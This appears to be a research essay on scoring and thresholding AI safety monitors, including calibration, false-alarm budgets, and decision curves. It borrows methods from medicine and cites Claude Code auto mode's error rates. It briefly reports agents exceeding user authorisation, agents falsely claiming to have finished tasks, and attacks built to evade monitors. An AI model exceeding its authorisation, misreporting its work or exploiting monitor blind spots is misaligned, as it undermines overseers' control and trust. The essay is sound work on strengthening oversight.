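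### What the even average does to low thresholds

Because the Brier score covers all thresholds, it gives little weight to any narrow range. Cost ratios from 1% to 3% make up 2% of its weight, and they contribute about 3% of monitor A's Brier score and 1% of monitor B's. Half of the weight is on cost ratios above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few people would say a false alarm is worse when reviewing an AI agent's dangerous actions.

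In this example, the result depends on the weighting. At a cost ratio of 2%, A's 40 misses and 15 false alarms give a regret of 0.0040, and B's 10 misses and 810 false alarms give 0.0026. B is better at cost ratios from about 0.1% to 3.6%, A is better from there up to 80%, and they tie everywhere else. A has the lower Brier score because it is better over a range more than 20 times as wide, and the score doesn't account for which cost ratios people are likely to use. Log loss gives low thresholds more weight, with cost ratios between 1% and 3% contributing 15% of A's total and 7% of B's, but A still scores better. A team that reviews everything above 2% would choose the wrong monitor if it relied on either score.

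Meteorologists can check for this problem with a Murphy diagram, which plots regret against the threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that if one forecast's curve is always below another's, the forecast with the lower curve is better under every proper score. The weights then don't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, as A's and B's do, two proper scores may rank the forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* reports a pair of forecasts that the Brier score and log loss rank in opposite orders.

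Two systems with the same average score can still differ in value at a particular threshold. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated systems for spotting blast cells, a type of immature blood cell, in medical images. They have the same resolution, and so the same Brier score, but one is more valuable to a clinician who acts at a probability of one quarter and the other to a clinician who acts at one half.

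How serious this is depends on how much the developer knows about the thresholds. A developer who has no idea what they will be has little basis for preferring one range to another, although weighting cost ratios evenly is still a choice, and log loss weights them differently. If the developer knows that staff will escalate at around 2%, averaging over all thresholds ignores that knowledge, a complaint that Assel and colleagues made about the Brier score in medicine. The developer could change the weights instead.

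### Calibration near the threshold

ECE has a similar weakness, because it weights a gap of a given size equally wherever it occurs. Suppose a developer using monitor B escalates at 2%, and there are two faulty versions of the monitor. The first gives the 900 high-scoring outputs 0.60 instead of 0.10. Its ECE is 0.045, but it flags the same outputs as the original. The second gives them 0.01. Its ECE is only 0.008, less than a fifth of the first version's, but nothing scores above 2%, so it misses all 100 dangerous outputs.

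A monitor needs very little calibration if it will be used at a single known threshold, c. Flores, Smith and colleagues observe that cases scoring above c only need to be dangerous more often than c, and cases scoring below c less often. If the threshold is uncertain, or the base rate may change, the scores have to be accurate across the whole range where the threshold could fall, which they call a threshold band. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a medical example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* A doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% mark that calls for immediate attention.

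Rossellini and colleagues prove that, at any threshold, the loss a user could avoid by reinterpreting the scores is at most the ECE. In the second faulty version of B, correcting the scores would reduce regret from 0.0098 to 0.0026, a reduction of 0.0072, which is within the ECE of 0.0081. But this guarantee is weak when danger is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor could miss every dangerous case and still have an ECE below 0.01, which would look excellent in most papers.

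A monitor's ECE is also hard to estimate. If the scores can take any value, hardly any two cases share one, so the estimate depends on how the researcher groups them. Rossellini and colleagues show that better estimation methods cannot remove this difficulty. They propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which researchers can estimate reliably from a sample. To calculate it, they find the interval of scores where the total of the scores differs most from the total of the outcomes, then divide that difference by the total number of cases. Reinterpreting the scores without changing their order can reduce a user's loss by at most twice this error. Requiring the order to stay the same rules out only odd policies, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but not when it is higher.

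Other researchers want protection against the odd policies too. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* describes Calibration Decision Loss, the worst loss that miscalibration could cause under any bounded proper score. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that estimating this loss takes a lot of data, as estimating ECE does. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces the first measure that protects every possible decision-maker and needs close to the minimum amount of data.

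These measures are designed to guard against the worst case for a developer who doesn't know the threshold, and are less useful to one who does. Cutoff Calibration Error gives the two faulty versions of monitor B the same values as ECE, 0.045 and 0.008, so it also ranks them in the wrong order for a team that escalates at 2%.

### Scores from a balanced test set

All of this assumes that a score means the same thing in deployment as it did in testing, which is rarely true if half of the test cases were dangerous. Some monitors assume an even split by design. One is LLaDA-Guard, which screens prompts and responses (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, *Safety Reconstructed*, 2026). It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, then converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that the two labels are equally common. Its ECE on test data was 0.0875, against 0.1384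 for a rival called Qwen3Guard, but neither number measures how well calibrated the scores would be in traffic that is almost entirely safe.

Flores, Smith and colleagues give the standard correction, which is simplest in odds:

deployment odds = test odds × (base-rate odds in deployment) / (base-rate odds in the test).

If one case in 100 is dangerous, a score of 0.80 from a balanced test corresponds to a corrected probability of about 4%. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, even a score of 0.90 corresponds to only about 0.9% (odds of 9 to 999).

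The correction also shows that decisions at these thresholds depend on the highest test scores. At this base rate, a 2% threshold corresponds to a test score of about 0.95, and thresholds from 1% to 3% correspond to test scores between 0.91 and 0.97. Test scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.9%, 1.9% and 9%, so small differences near the top become large relative differences. A monitor could be badly calibrated below 0.90 without affecting any of these decisions. It could also have a low ECE on the test set and still give probabilities in deployment that are several times too high or too low.

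The correction still assumes that only the proportion of dangerous cases differs between test and deployment. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) relies on the same kind of assumption to predict antibiotic resistance at hospitals that did not supply training data. A hospital enters its local rate of resistance, and the software adjusts each patient's probability. The assumption is plausible for bacteria but less so for AI monitors if the dangerous cases in the test are staged attacks and those in deployment are not.

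The developer must also know the base rate in deployment. One method estimates it from the monitor's scores without any labels, with mixed results so far. When Guo and colleagues applied it to Jev, F1, an average of precision and detection rate, fell from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled cases raised F1 to 0.793, although it lowered F1 slightly on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) had more success with the label-free method in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. It reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where calibration was worst, but recalibrating with labelled data reduced it much further. They also found that moderate changes in the base rate did less damage than Jev's existing miscalibration. None of their tests was designed to test a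 fall from one dangerous case in two to one in 1,000.

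## The case for a fixed false-alarm budget

A monitor's false-alarm rate and detection rate, like its AUROC, do not depend on how common danger is, so developers can use them to compare monitors without knowing the base rate in deployment. The usual practice is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the detection rate there. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor configurations this way in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 agent transcripts and allowing false alarms on up to 10% of the harmless ones. Gao (2026) tests limits of 5% and 10% in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and cites SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of attacks designed to evade monitors, as evidence that capable monitors still have blind spots at a 1% false-alarm rate.

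For the two invented monitors, a 1% budget allows 99 false alarms among the 9,900 safe outputs. Flagging all of Monitor A's high-scoring outputs uses only 15 of these, and the monitor detects about 60 of the 100 dangerous outputs. Monitor B uses all 99 within its top group of 900 and detects about 11. These figures assume that staff can flag a random subset of outputs with equal scores. If they must flag all or none of them, Monitor B is unusable at 1%, because flagging its top group produces a false-alarm rate of 8.2%. Monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 have the same problem. Averaging several ratings, as Pramod and colleagues do, gives finer scores.

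### Why cap false alarms

The main reason to fix a false-alarm budget is that reviewers have limited time. When dangerous outputs are rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the workload is roughly the false-alarm rate times the number of outputs. A team that can read 100 flags a day out of 10,000 outputs can handle a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Reading the 100 highest-scoring outputs would take the same time, but staff would have to wait until the end of the day to identify them. A threshold fixed in advance also works for a monitor that has to stop a command before it runs.

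Too many alarms also make reviewers worse at their job. Yang, Hu and colleagues warn in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) that a high false-alarm rate can overwhelm human oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

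A cap on false alarms also lets the developer set a threshold without estimating the loss that escalation prevents. The cost-loss rule needs that estimate, and few people could defend one for a leaked credential or a sabotaged training run, but a manager usually knows how many flags the team can read. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) makes the same argument in medicine, where practitioners can find error costs harder to choose and interpret than an upper limit on an error rate.

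Finally, an outsider can check a false-alarm rate fairly easily, because ordinary traffic supplies thousands of safe cases. Benchmarks made only of attacks cannot be used to measure that rate, so *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* adds honest trajectories to an existing set of attacks. Researchers can then set thresholds for different false-alarm budgets.

Without a common false-alarm rate, two monitors can be impossible to rank. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that audited agents' actions detected 81.5% of unsafe trajectories and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Another version, which used tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor, detected 72.8%, flagged 5.9%, and used less than a third as many tokens. Neither is better on both error rates. Monitors are easier to compare when they create the same amount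 of human review. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. For the same amount of review, simple classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many of these failures as the best language-model judge.

Companies do not always publish both a monitor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. OpenAI tested its trajectory monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which its agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity actions, but OpenAI gave neither rate. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the share of staged attacks that reach human review, because later filters can discard cases that the monitor flagged. This is a good idea, but none of the paper's five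 recommendations covers the false-alarm rate, so a pipeline could score 100% by sending every transcript to reviewers.

### The link to Neyman–Pearson testing

As an optimisation problem, the practice is to

maximise the detection rate, subject to false-alarm rate ≤ α,

where α is the budget. Gao writes the problem in this form, and so do Pramod and colleagues, who add a condition about time. They count a detection only if the monitor's first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the harmful goal. In their transcripts of prompt injections, where a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, that window had a median length of just two messages. It was ten messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, yet every monitor they tested was poor at placing its first flag inside the window in those attacks.

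Statisticians have studied the basic problem since the 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used it to design hypothesis tests. The hypothesis under test here is that a case is safe. A false alarm rejects a true hypothesis, which statisticians call a type I error, and a miss is a type II error. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) restates for classifiers, identifies the best possible rule. For each case x, compute the likelihood ratio

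P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe),

and flag the case if the ratio exceeds a cutoff chosen to use up the budget. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more.

The odds that a case is dangerous equal its likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds, so ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by probability of danger. An ideal monitor would escalate cases in the same order under a budget as under the cost-loss rule, and only the stopping point would differ.

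Statisticians usually cap the more serious error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where the more serious error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. AI developers mostly cap false alarms, which are the less serious error. To cap misses instead, they would need a representative sample of dangerous cases to set the threshold, and few have one.

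### Setting the threshold from data

Choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of a sample of safe cases does not reliably keep the true false-alarm rate within a 5% budget. When Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, the true rate was above 5% in about half of them, because a threshold fitted exactly to a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. A family of methods called risk control adds a margin for this error.

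Suppose a developer has 999 safe output sequences not used to train the monitor, and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

1. Run the monitor on each sequence and record its most suspicious score, since an alarm at any step is a false alarm for the whole sequence.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of the 999 sequences would raise an alarm.
3. To keep the rate within 1% on average, add one imaginary false alarm and require (false alarms + 1)/(999 + 1) ≤ 1%. This allows nine.
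4. To be 95% confident about the particular threshold chosen, lower the allowance until a true rate above 1% would produce so few alarms at most 5% of the time. By Tong and colleagues' formula, this allows four.

The guarantee in step 3 holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. A developer has just one sample, and a threshold that allows nine alarms still has about a 46% chance of exceeding the budget. The 95% guarantee requires a stricter threshold, which reduces detection somewhat.

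In July 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using monitors that watch an output as a model produces it. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B worked on problems from the MATH dataset while a separate model scored each step of their solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The other experiments used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, and FineHarm, a set of single exchanges labeled for harmful content.

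The baselines were two versions of the e-valuator, a more complicated method that trains a separate estimator for every step and raises an alarm when the scores so far look sufficiently more typical of bad outputs than of good ones. All the methods stayed within their false-alarm budgets except one version of the e-valuator, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. That version also caught the most wrong solutions at tight budgets, while the other caught about as many as the 95%-confidence threshold. On the maths problems, the simple thresholds raised an alarm about halfway through the solution on average, and both versions of the e-valuator did so much later.

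Detection depended more on the quality of the underlying score than on the method. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations, where a general safety classifier supplied the scores. In a further test on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm budget of around 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%. A 30% budget would produce far too many false alarms for human reviewers, though it could suit a first stage that passes cases to another model.

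Schirmer and colleagues also tried capping the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. Misses stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate was high when the limit was strict.

Either guarantee holds only if deployment resembles the calibration data. Gao used activations to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set, or 14 to 15 of 75 safe cases. Chance would produce a result as bad as the main monitor's 14 false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have differed from the calibration cases. The false-alarm rate can also fall well below the budget. On a set of high-stakes prompts, a threshold set for 5% produced only 0.7%, partly because a guarantee based on 69 safe cases requires a very cautious threshold. Because the actual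 false-alarm rate can differ this much from the budget, researchers should report it alongside the detection rate.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually complete error rates for a monitor in commercial use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. All other actions go to its first stage, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. Only the actions flagged there go to a second stage, which reasons about each one before deciding.

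| | Safe actions flagged | Overeager actions missed | Staged data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The safe actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use. The overeager actions were real cases of the agent exceeding what its user had authorised. For every 10,000 safe actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40, but it more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

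A false alarm here is less disruptive than a human review. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still wanted few false alarms, since auto mode is meant to let the agent work without interruptions.

The 0.4% is much more certain than the 17%, which rests on 52 actions. Nine misses out of 52 would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 8% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% is presumably an average over repeated runs, since it is not a whole number of actions out of 52.) An employee had rejected each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so if people overlook subtler cases, the set contains too few of them. GovAI makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's evidence that its internal monitor flags everything employees flag.

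Auto mode did far worse on a deliberately difficult workload. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It let through 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and flagged 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because the workloads were so different. But the 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to only one kind of traffic, so a team with more ambiguous requests could exceed its budget many times over without changing any setting.

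By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate alongside these figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones more accurately and how much came from blocking more.

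### Objections to a fixed budget

Critics can fairly object that a false-alarm budget still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is, but hides it. With the two auditors from *Efficient Auditing*, a 10% cap on false alarms rules out the full audit, while a 12% cap makes it the better choice. If 1% of trajectories are unsafe, the full audit has the lower regret only when a miss is at least about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who picks a cap of 10% over 12% has taken a position on that ratio, probably without noticing. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve problems with capped error rates, by searching for the error weights that produce the required rates.

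Defenders can reply that staffing limits how many outputs a team can review, however bad anyone thinks a miss is. The trade-off between misses and false alarms that the budget implies is then useful because it can show that the team is too small. For example, a 1% budget leaves unread many of monitor B's outputs that have a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a developer who thinks anything above 2% deserves a review needs more reviewers. This reply justifies only caps that come from staffing, not a round number such as 1% or 5% that a researcher copied from earlier papers.

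A cap also doesn't penalize false alarms below the limit. Under a 1% budget, two monitors that each detect 80% of dangerous cases get the same score even if one flags 0.9% of safe cases and the other 0.1%, although the first creates nine times as much needless work.

The same false-alarm rate can mean very different workloads. At 10,000 outputs a day, 1% is about 100 false alarms, which a small team could read. Over ten million trajectories, it is 100,000. Researchers consider 1% strict, but the rate of moderate alerts in OpenAI's internal monitoring was below 0.01%. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. Auto mode flags 0.4% of safe actions, but at Gusto, a payroll company, about one session in ten includes a blocked action. Developers can set their own rate by dividing the number of alarms they can handle in a day by their daily volume. That rate may be far too low to measure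 on a benchmark with a few hundred safe cases.

Finally, a detection rate at one budget reveals little about the rates at nearby budgets. The curves of monitors A and B cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so a paper would recommend A if it used a limit of 1% or 5%, but B if it used Pramod and colleagues' limit of 10%. Reporting detection rates at several budgets, as Gao does, would show this reversal. Tong and colleagues plot the whole curve with a band around it, so that before choosing a false-alarm limit, users can see how much detection they would lose at each one and how certain that estimate is.

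## The case for net benefit and decision curves

A developer can know a monitor's AUROC, its calibration error and its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate without knowing whether using the monitor is better than reviewing every output or reviewing none. Doctors had the same problem with models that predict disease. There is no set AUROC above which a model is worth using, and it wasn't clear how to choose between a model with better calibration and one with better ranking. A full decision analysis could answer these questions, but it often requires extra data on costs and patients' preferences. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a simpler method that needs only the data used to test the model.

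In *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, Talluri and Shete (2016) tried that measure on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands behind the prostate. They explain that a pathologist can confirm the spread only after the surgeon has decided whether to remove the glands. Removing healthy glands can cause lasting incontinence, but leaving cancerous ones can let the cancer return.

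Suppose a patient would want the glands removed if the risk of spread were 10% or more. The cost-loss rule implies that this patient considers a missed spread nine times as bad as a needless removal. Vickers and Elkin use the threshold both to decide which patients the model would treat and to weight its errors. They can then calculate whether acting on the model does more good than treating everyone or treating no one.

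### What net benefit measures

In the cost-loss model, reviewing a dangerous output gains L − C, the loss prevented minus the cost of the review. Reviewing a safe output loses C. Outputs that nobody reviews count as zero, so a team that reviews nothing also gets zero. For a whole set of outputs,

total gain = true positives × (L − C) − false positives × C.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace this formula to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who published it in 1884. Vickers and Elkin divide it by the number of cases, n, and by L − C, so that each true positive counts as 1. Since C/(L − C) equals c/(1 − c), the result is

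net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × c/(1 − c).

Net benefit is measured in true positives. At a 2% threshold, each false alarm cancels 1/49 of a true positive, so Monitor B's 90 true positives and 810 false alarms per 10,000 outputs give a net benefit of 90 − 810/49 = 73.5. This is equivalent to catching 73.5 dangerous outputs with no false alarms.

| Net benefit per 10,000 outputs | 2% threshold | 5% threshold |
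|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Monitor B | 73.5 | 47.4 |
| Review everything | −102.0 | −421.1 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 |

If a review costs 20 and prevents a loss of 1,000 whenever the output is dangerous, monitor B gains 72,000 at the 2% threshold and monitor A gains 58,500. Reviewing everything loses 100,000, because the team pays for 9,900 needless reviews to find 100 dangerous outputs.

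At any single threshold, net benefit ranks monitors exactly as regret does. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals π − regret/(1 − c), where π is the base rate. The advantage of net benefit is its zero point, which is the score for reviewing nothing. Regret is measured against a perfect monitor, so a developer can't tell from a regret of 0.0026 whether to use the monitor at all. If a monitor's net benefit is negative, the developer would do better to review nothing.

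*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends counting the interventions a model avoids when the usual practice is to treat everyone. At the 2% threshold, monitor B avoids 9,090 needless reviews but misses 10 dangerous outputs. Each miss offsets 49 avoided reviews, so the result is equivalent to avoiding 8,600 reviews without missing any dangerous outputs. Monitor A's figure is 7,925, so B still ranks higher.

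### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the decision threshold. Monitor A's curve falls only from 60 at a threshold just above 0.4% to 58 at 10%, because A raises only 15 false alarms. Monitor B's curve starts near 90 and falls steeply to zero at 10%, where B stops flagging anything. The curves cross at about 3.6%, where the monitors' regrets are also equal. The line for reviewing everything reaches zero at the base rate of 1% and is negative above it.

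In medicine, treating everyone is often a serious alternative to using a test. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new marker would send 72 of the men for biopsy and find 22 of the aggressive tumours. Compared with biopsying everyone, it would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three aggressive tumours. If a doctor would do at most 10 biopsies to find one such tumour, the threshold is 10%, and biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men, compared with 16.4 for the marker. At a threshold of 20%, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3. The marker's detection rate of 88% and false-alarm rate of 67% don't show which option is better at either threshold.

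Some established models fail this comparison. Vickers and colleagues cite a British study in which the Framingham model, a standard tool for predicting heart disease, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold. A model can fail even if it ranks patients well. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

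### Two tests with the same AUROC

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated the Brier score and net benefit for invented cases in which clinicians would readily agree on the better test. In their main example, 20% of patients have a condition, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, that is fatal if doctors miss it but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment. Doctors would therefore treat at a low risk, such as 5%. The example compares two yes-or-no tests, one that rarely raises a false alarm and one that rarely misses a case.

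| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Brier score, yes-or-no answers | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Brier score, recalibrated risks | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the Brier score favours the specific test, while net benefit favours the sensitive one at 5% and 10%.

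The first row of Brier scores counts a yes-or-no test's positive result as a probability of 1 and its negative result as 0, so the score equals the share of patients the test gets wrong. The other row instead uses the actual risk among patients who receive each result. For the specific test, that risk is 71% after a positive result and 12% after a negative one. For the sensitive test, it is 32% and 2%.

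The table's net benefits are calculated from the tests' yes-or-no answers, assuming that doctors treat exactly the patients who test positive. A doctor who used the recalibrated risks with a 5% threshold would treat everyone given the specific test, since even a negative result leaves a 12% risk. The net benefit would then be 0.158, the same as for treating everyone without a test. That is much better than the table's 0.098 but still below the sensitive test's 0.169, so the conclusion holds either way.

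Assel and colleagues found a similar reversal between two miscalibrated models with the same AUROC. The model that underestimated risk had the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the one that overestimated risk had the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). That threshold implies that a miss is much worse than a needless treatment, which makes overestimating risk the safer error.

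Net benefit's success here is unsurprising, because Assel and colleagues calculated it at thresholds that reflected the same clinical judgement they used to decide which test was better. They acknowledge that this judgement is "hardwired" into the measure. Their examples are good evidence against choosing a test by its average performance over all thresholds when doctors know roughly which ones they will use. Flores and colleagues answer this criticism by averaging over a narrower range, and the examples are not evidence against doing that. Assel and colleagues don't reject the Brier score entirely, and have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

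### Choosing a plausible range

To use a decision curve, clinicians need to agree only on a range of reasonable thresholds, not on a single one. Vickers and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with a urologist's reasoning about prostate biopsies. The urologist would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, so his threshold is about 10%, though he can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. He also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The curve therefore needs to cover only thresholds from 5% to 20%.

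The range of thresholds depends on the decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery for ovarian tumours. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. More effective treatments also lower the threshold. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, it is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold is 5%.

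Vickers and colleagues argue that a model cannot guide the decisions of doctors who have no idea what threshold would be reasonable. A predicted risk of 40% doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know whether 40% is high or low.

More than 1,500 papers mentioned decision curve analysis in their abstracts in 2022, and *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) lists what often goes wrong. Some researchers don't say which decision the model is for. Others plot thresholds that nobody would use, such as an 80% risk of cancer before a biopsy, or test the model on the data they used to build it. The most serious error is to choose the threshold after seeing the curve. If a cancer model beats the alternatives only between 25% and 50%, some researchers recommend using it with a threshold in that range. But doctors usually biopsy at a risk of around 10%, and at that threshold the model does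 more harm than biopsying everyone.

Another way to choose the cutoff from the data is to maximise the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference known as the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the threshold equal to the base rate. If one in 10,000 monitored outputs is dangerous, this means treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

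*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* describes a task similar to an AI monitor's, because its model selects which cell samples to escalate for expert review or further tissue tests. The researchers plotted thresholds from 5% to 95% but committed in advance to drawing conclusions only from 5% to 30%. This is a sensible compromise, since readers can see the whole curve but the researchers can't base their conclusions on whichever part is most flattering.

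### Averaging net benefit across thresholds

When two decision curves cross within the plausible range, neither model is best for everyone, but a hospital may still have to choose one. Talluri and Shete proposed comparing the area under each curve, with more weight on the thresholds that more patients hold. They estimate these weights from each patient's predicted risk and whether the patient was treated. If most patients with a 10% risk chose treatment, for example, most thresholds are probably below 10%. The method starts by assuming that all thresholds are equally common, then revises the estimate until it converges.

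Talluri and Shete tested the idea on simulated groups of 10,000 patients, most of whom had low thresholds. They compared two models over thresholds from 15% to 45%. One model was better up to 27%, and the other was better above that. The unweighted areas were too close to separate the models, but the weighted area favoured the one that did better at low thresholds. The simulated patients had the treatment exactly when their risk exceeded their threshold. Real patients and doctors also act on information that isn't in the model, so inferring thresholds from hospital records in the same way could give the wrong values.

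In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) object to averaging net benefit across thresholds. Net benefit counts a true positive as 1 at every threshold. This doesn't matter when comparing models at a single threshold, but an average assumes that treatment is worth the same to every patient who needs it, and that thresholds differ only because needless treatment hurts some people more than others. They imagine a population in which half the people have little at stake and a threshold of 10%, while the other half are frail, face a life-or-death decision and have a threshold of 11%. A plain average would give both groups' decisions equal weight, even though the second group has far more at stake.

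The objection affects the choice between monitors A and B. Suppose a company's teams have thresholds spread evenly between 1% and 7%. If catching a dangerous output is worth the same to every team but reviews cost some teams more, A has the higher average net benefit, at 59.4 per 10,000 outputs against 56.0 for B. If reviews cost every team the same but some teams have more to lose from a miss, B is better, with an average gain worth the cost of 2,019 reviews against 1,871 for A. The second assumption seems more realistic for a company whose reviewers serve every team, because some agents can do far more damage than others.

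To correct the average, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues effectively multiply the net benefit at each threshold by the value of a true positive there. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins, for instance, its net benefit counts half as much. Someone has to estimate these values, however, which decision curve analysis was designed to avoid. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend their measure as a supplement to the decision curve. Unweighted averages remain in use. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, adds up net benefit over thresholds from 5% to 50% for models that screen for opioid misuse.

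### Cost curves

Computer scientists have their own version of the decision curve, the cost curve, which shows expected loss instead of benefit. One type, the Brier curve, sets the threshold equal to the cost ratio. Its height is twice the regret, so it is a Murphy diagram on a different scale, and the area under it is the Brier score. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) prove that a decision curve and a Brier curve always favour the same model at any given threshold.

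Decision curves and Brier curves can disagree when averaged over thresholds, because they make different assumptions about the harm from each kind of error. A decision curve keeps the harm of a miss constant and lets the harm of a false alarm rise with the threshold. A Brier curve keeps the sum of the two harms constant, so the harm of a miss falls as the harm of a false alarm rises. Millard and colleagues think both harms often change in medicine. Older men, for example, have a higher risk of complications from a prostate biopsy and fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer. But there is rarely a reason for one harm to fall by exactly as much as the other rises, so they advise working out the harms for each use instead of relying on either plot's defaults.

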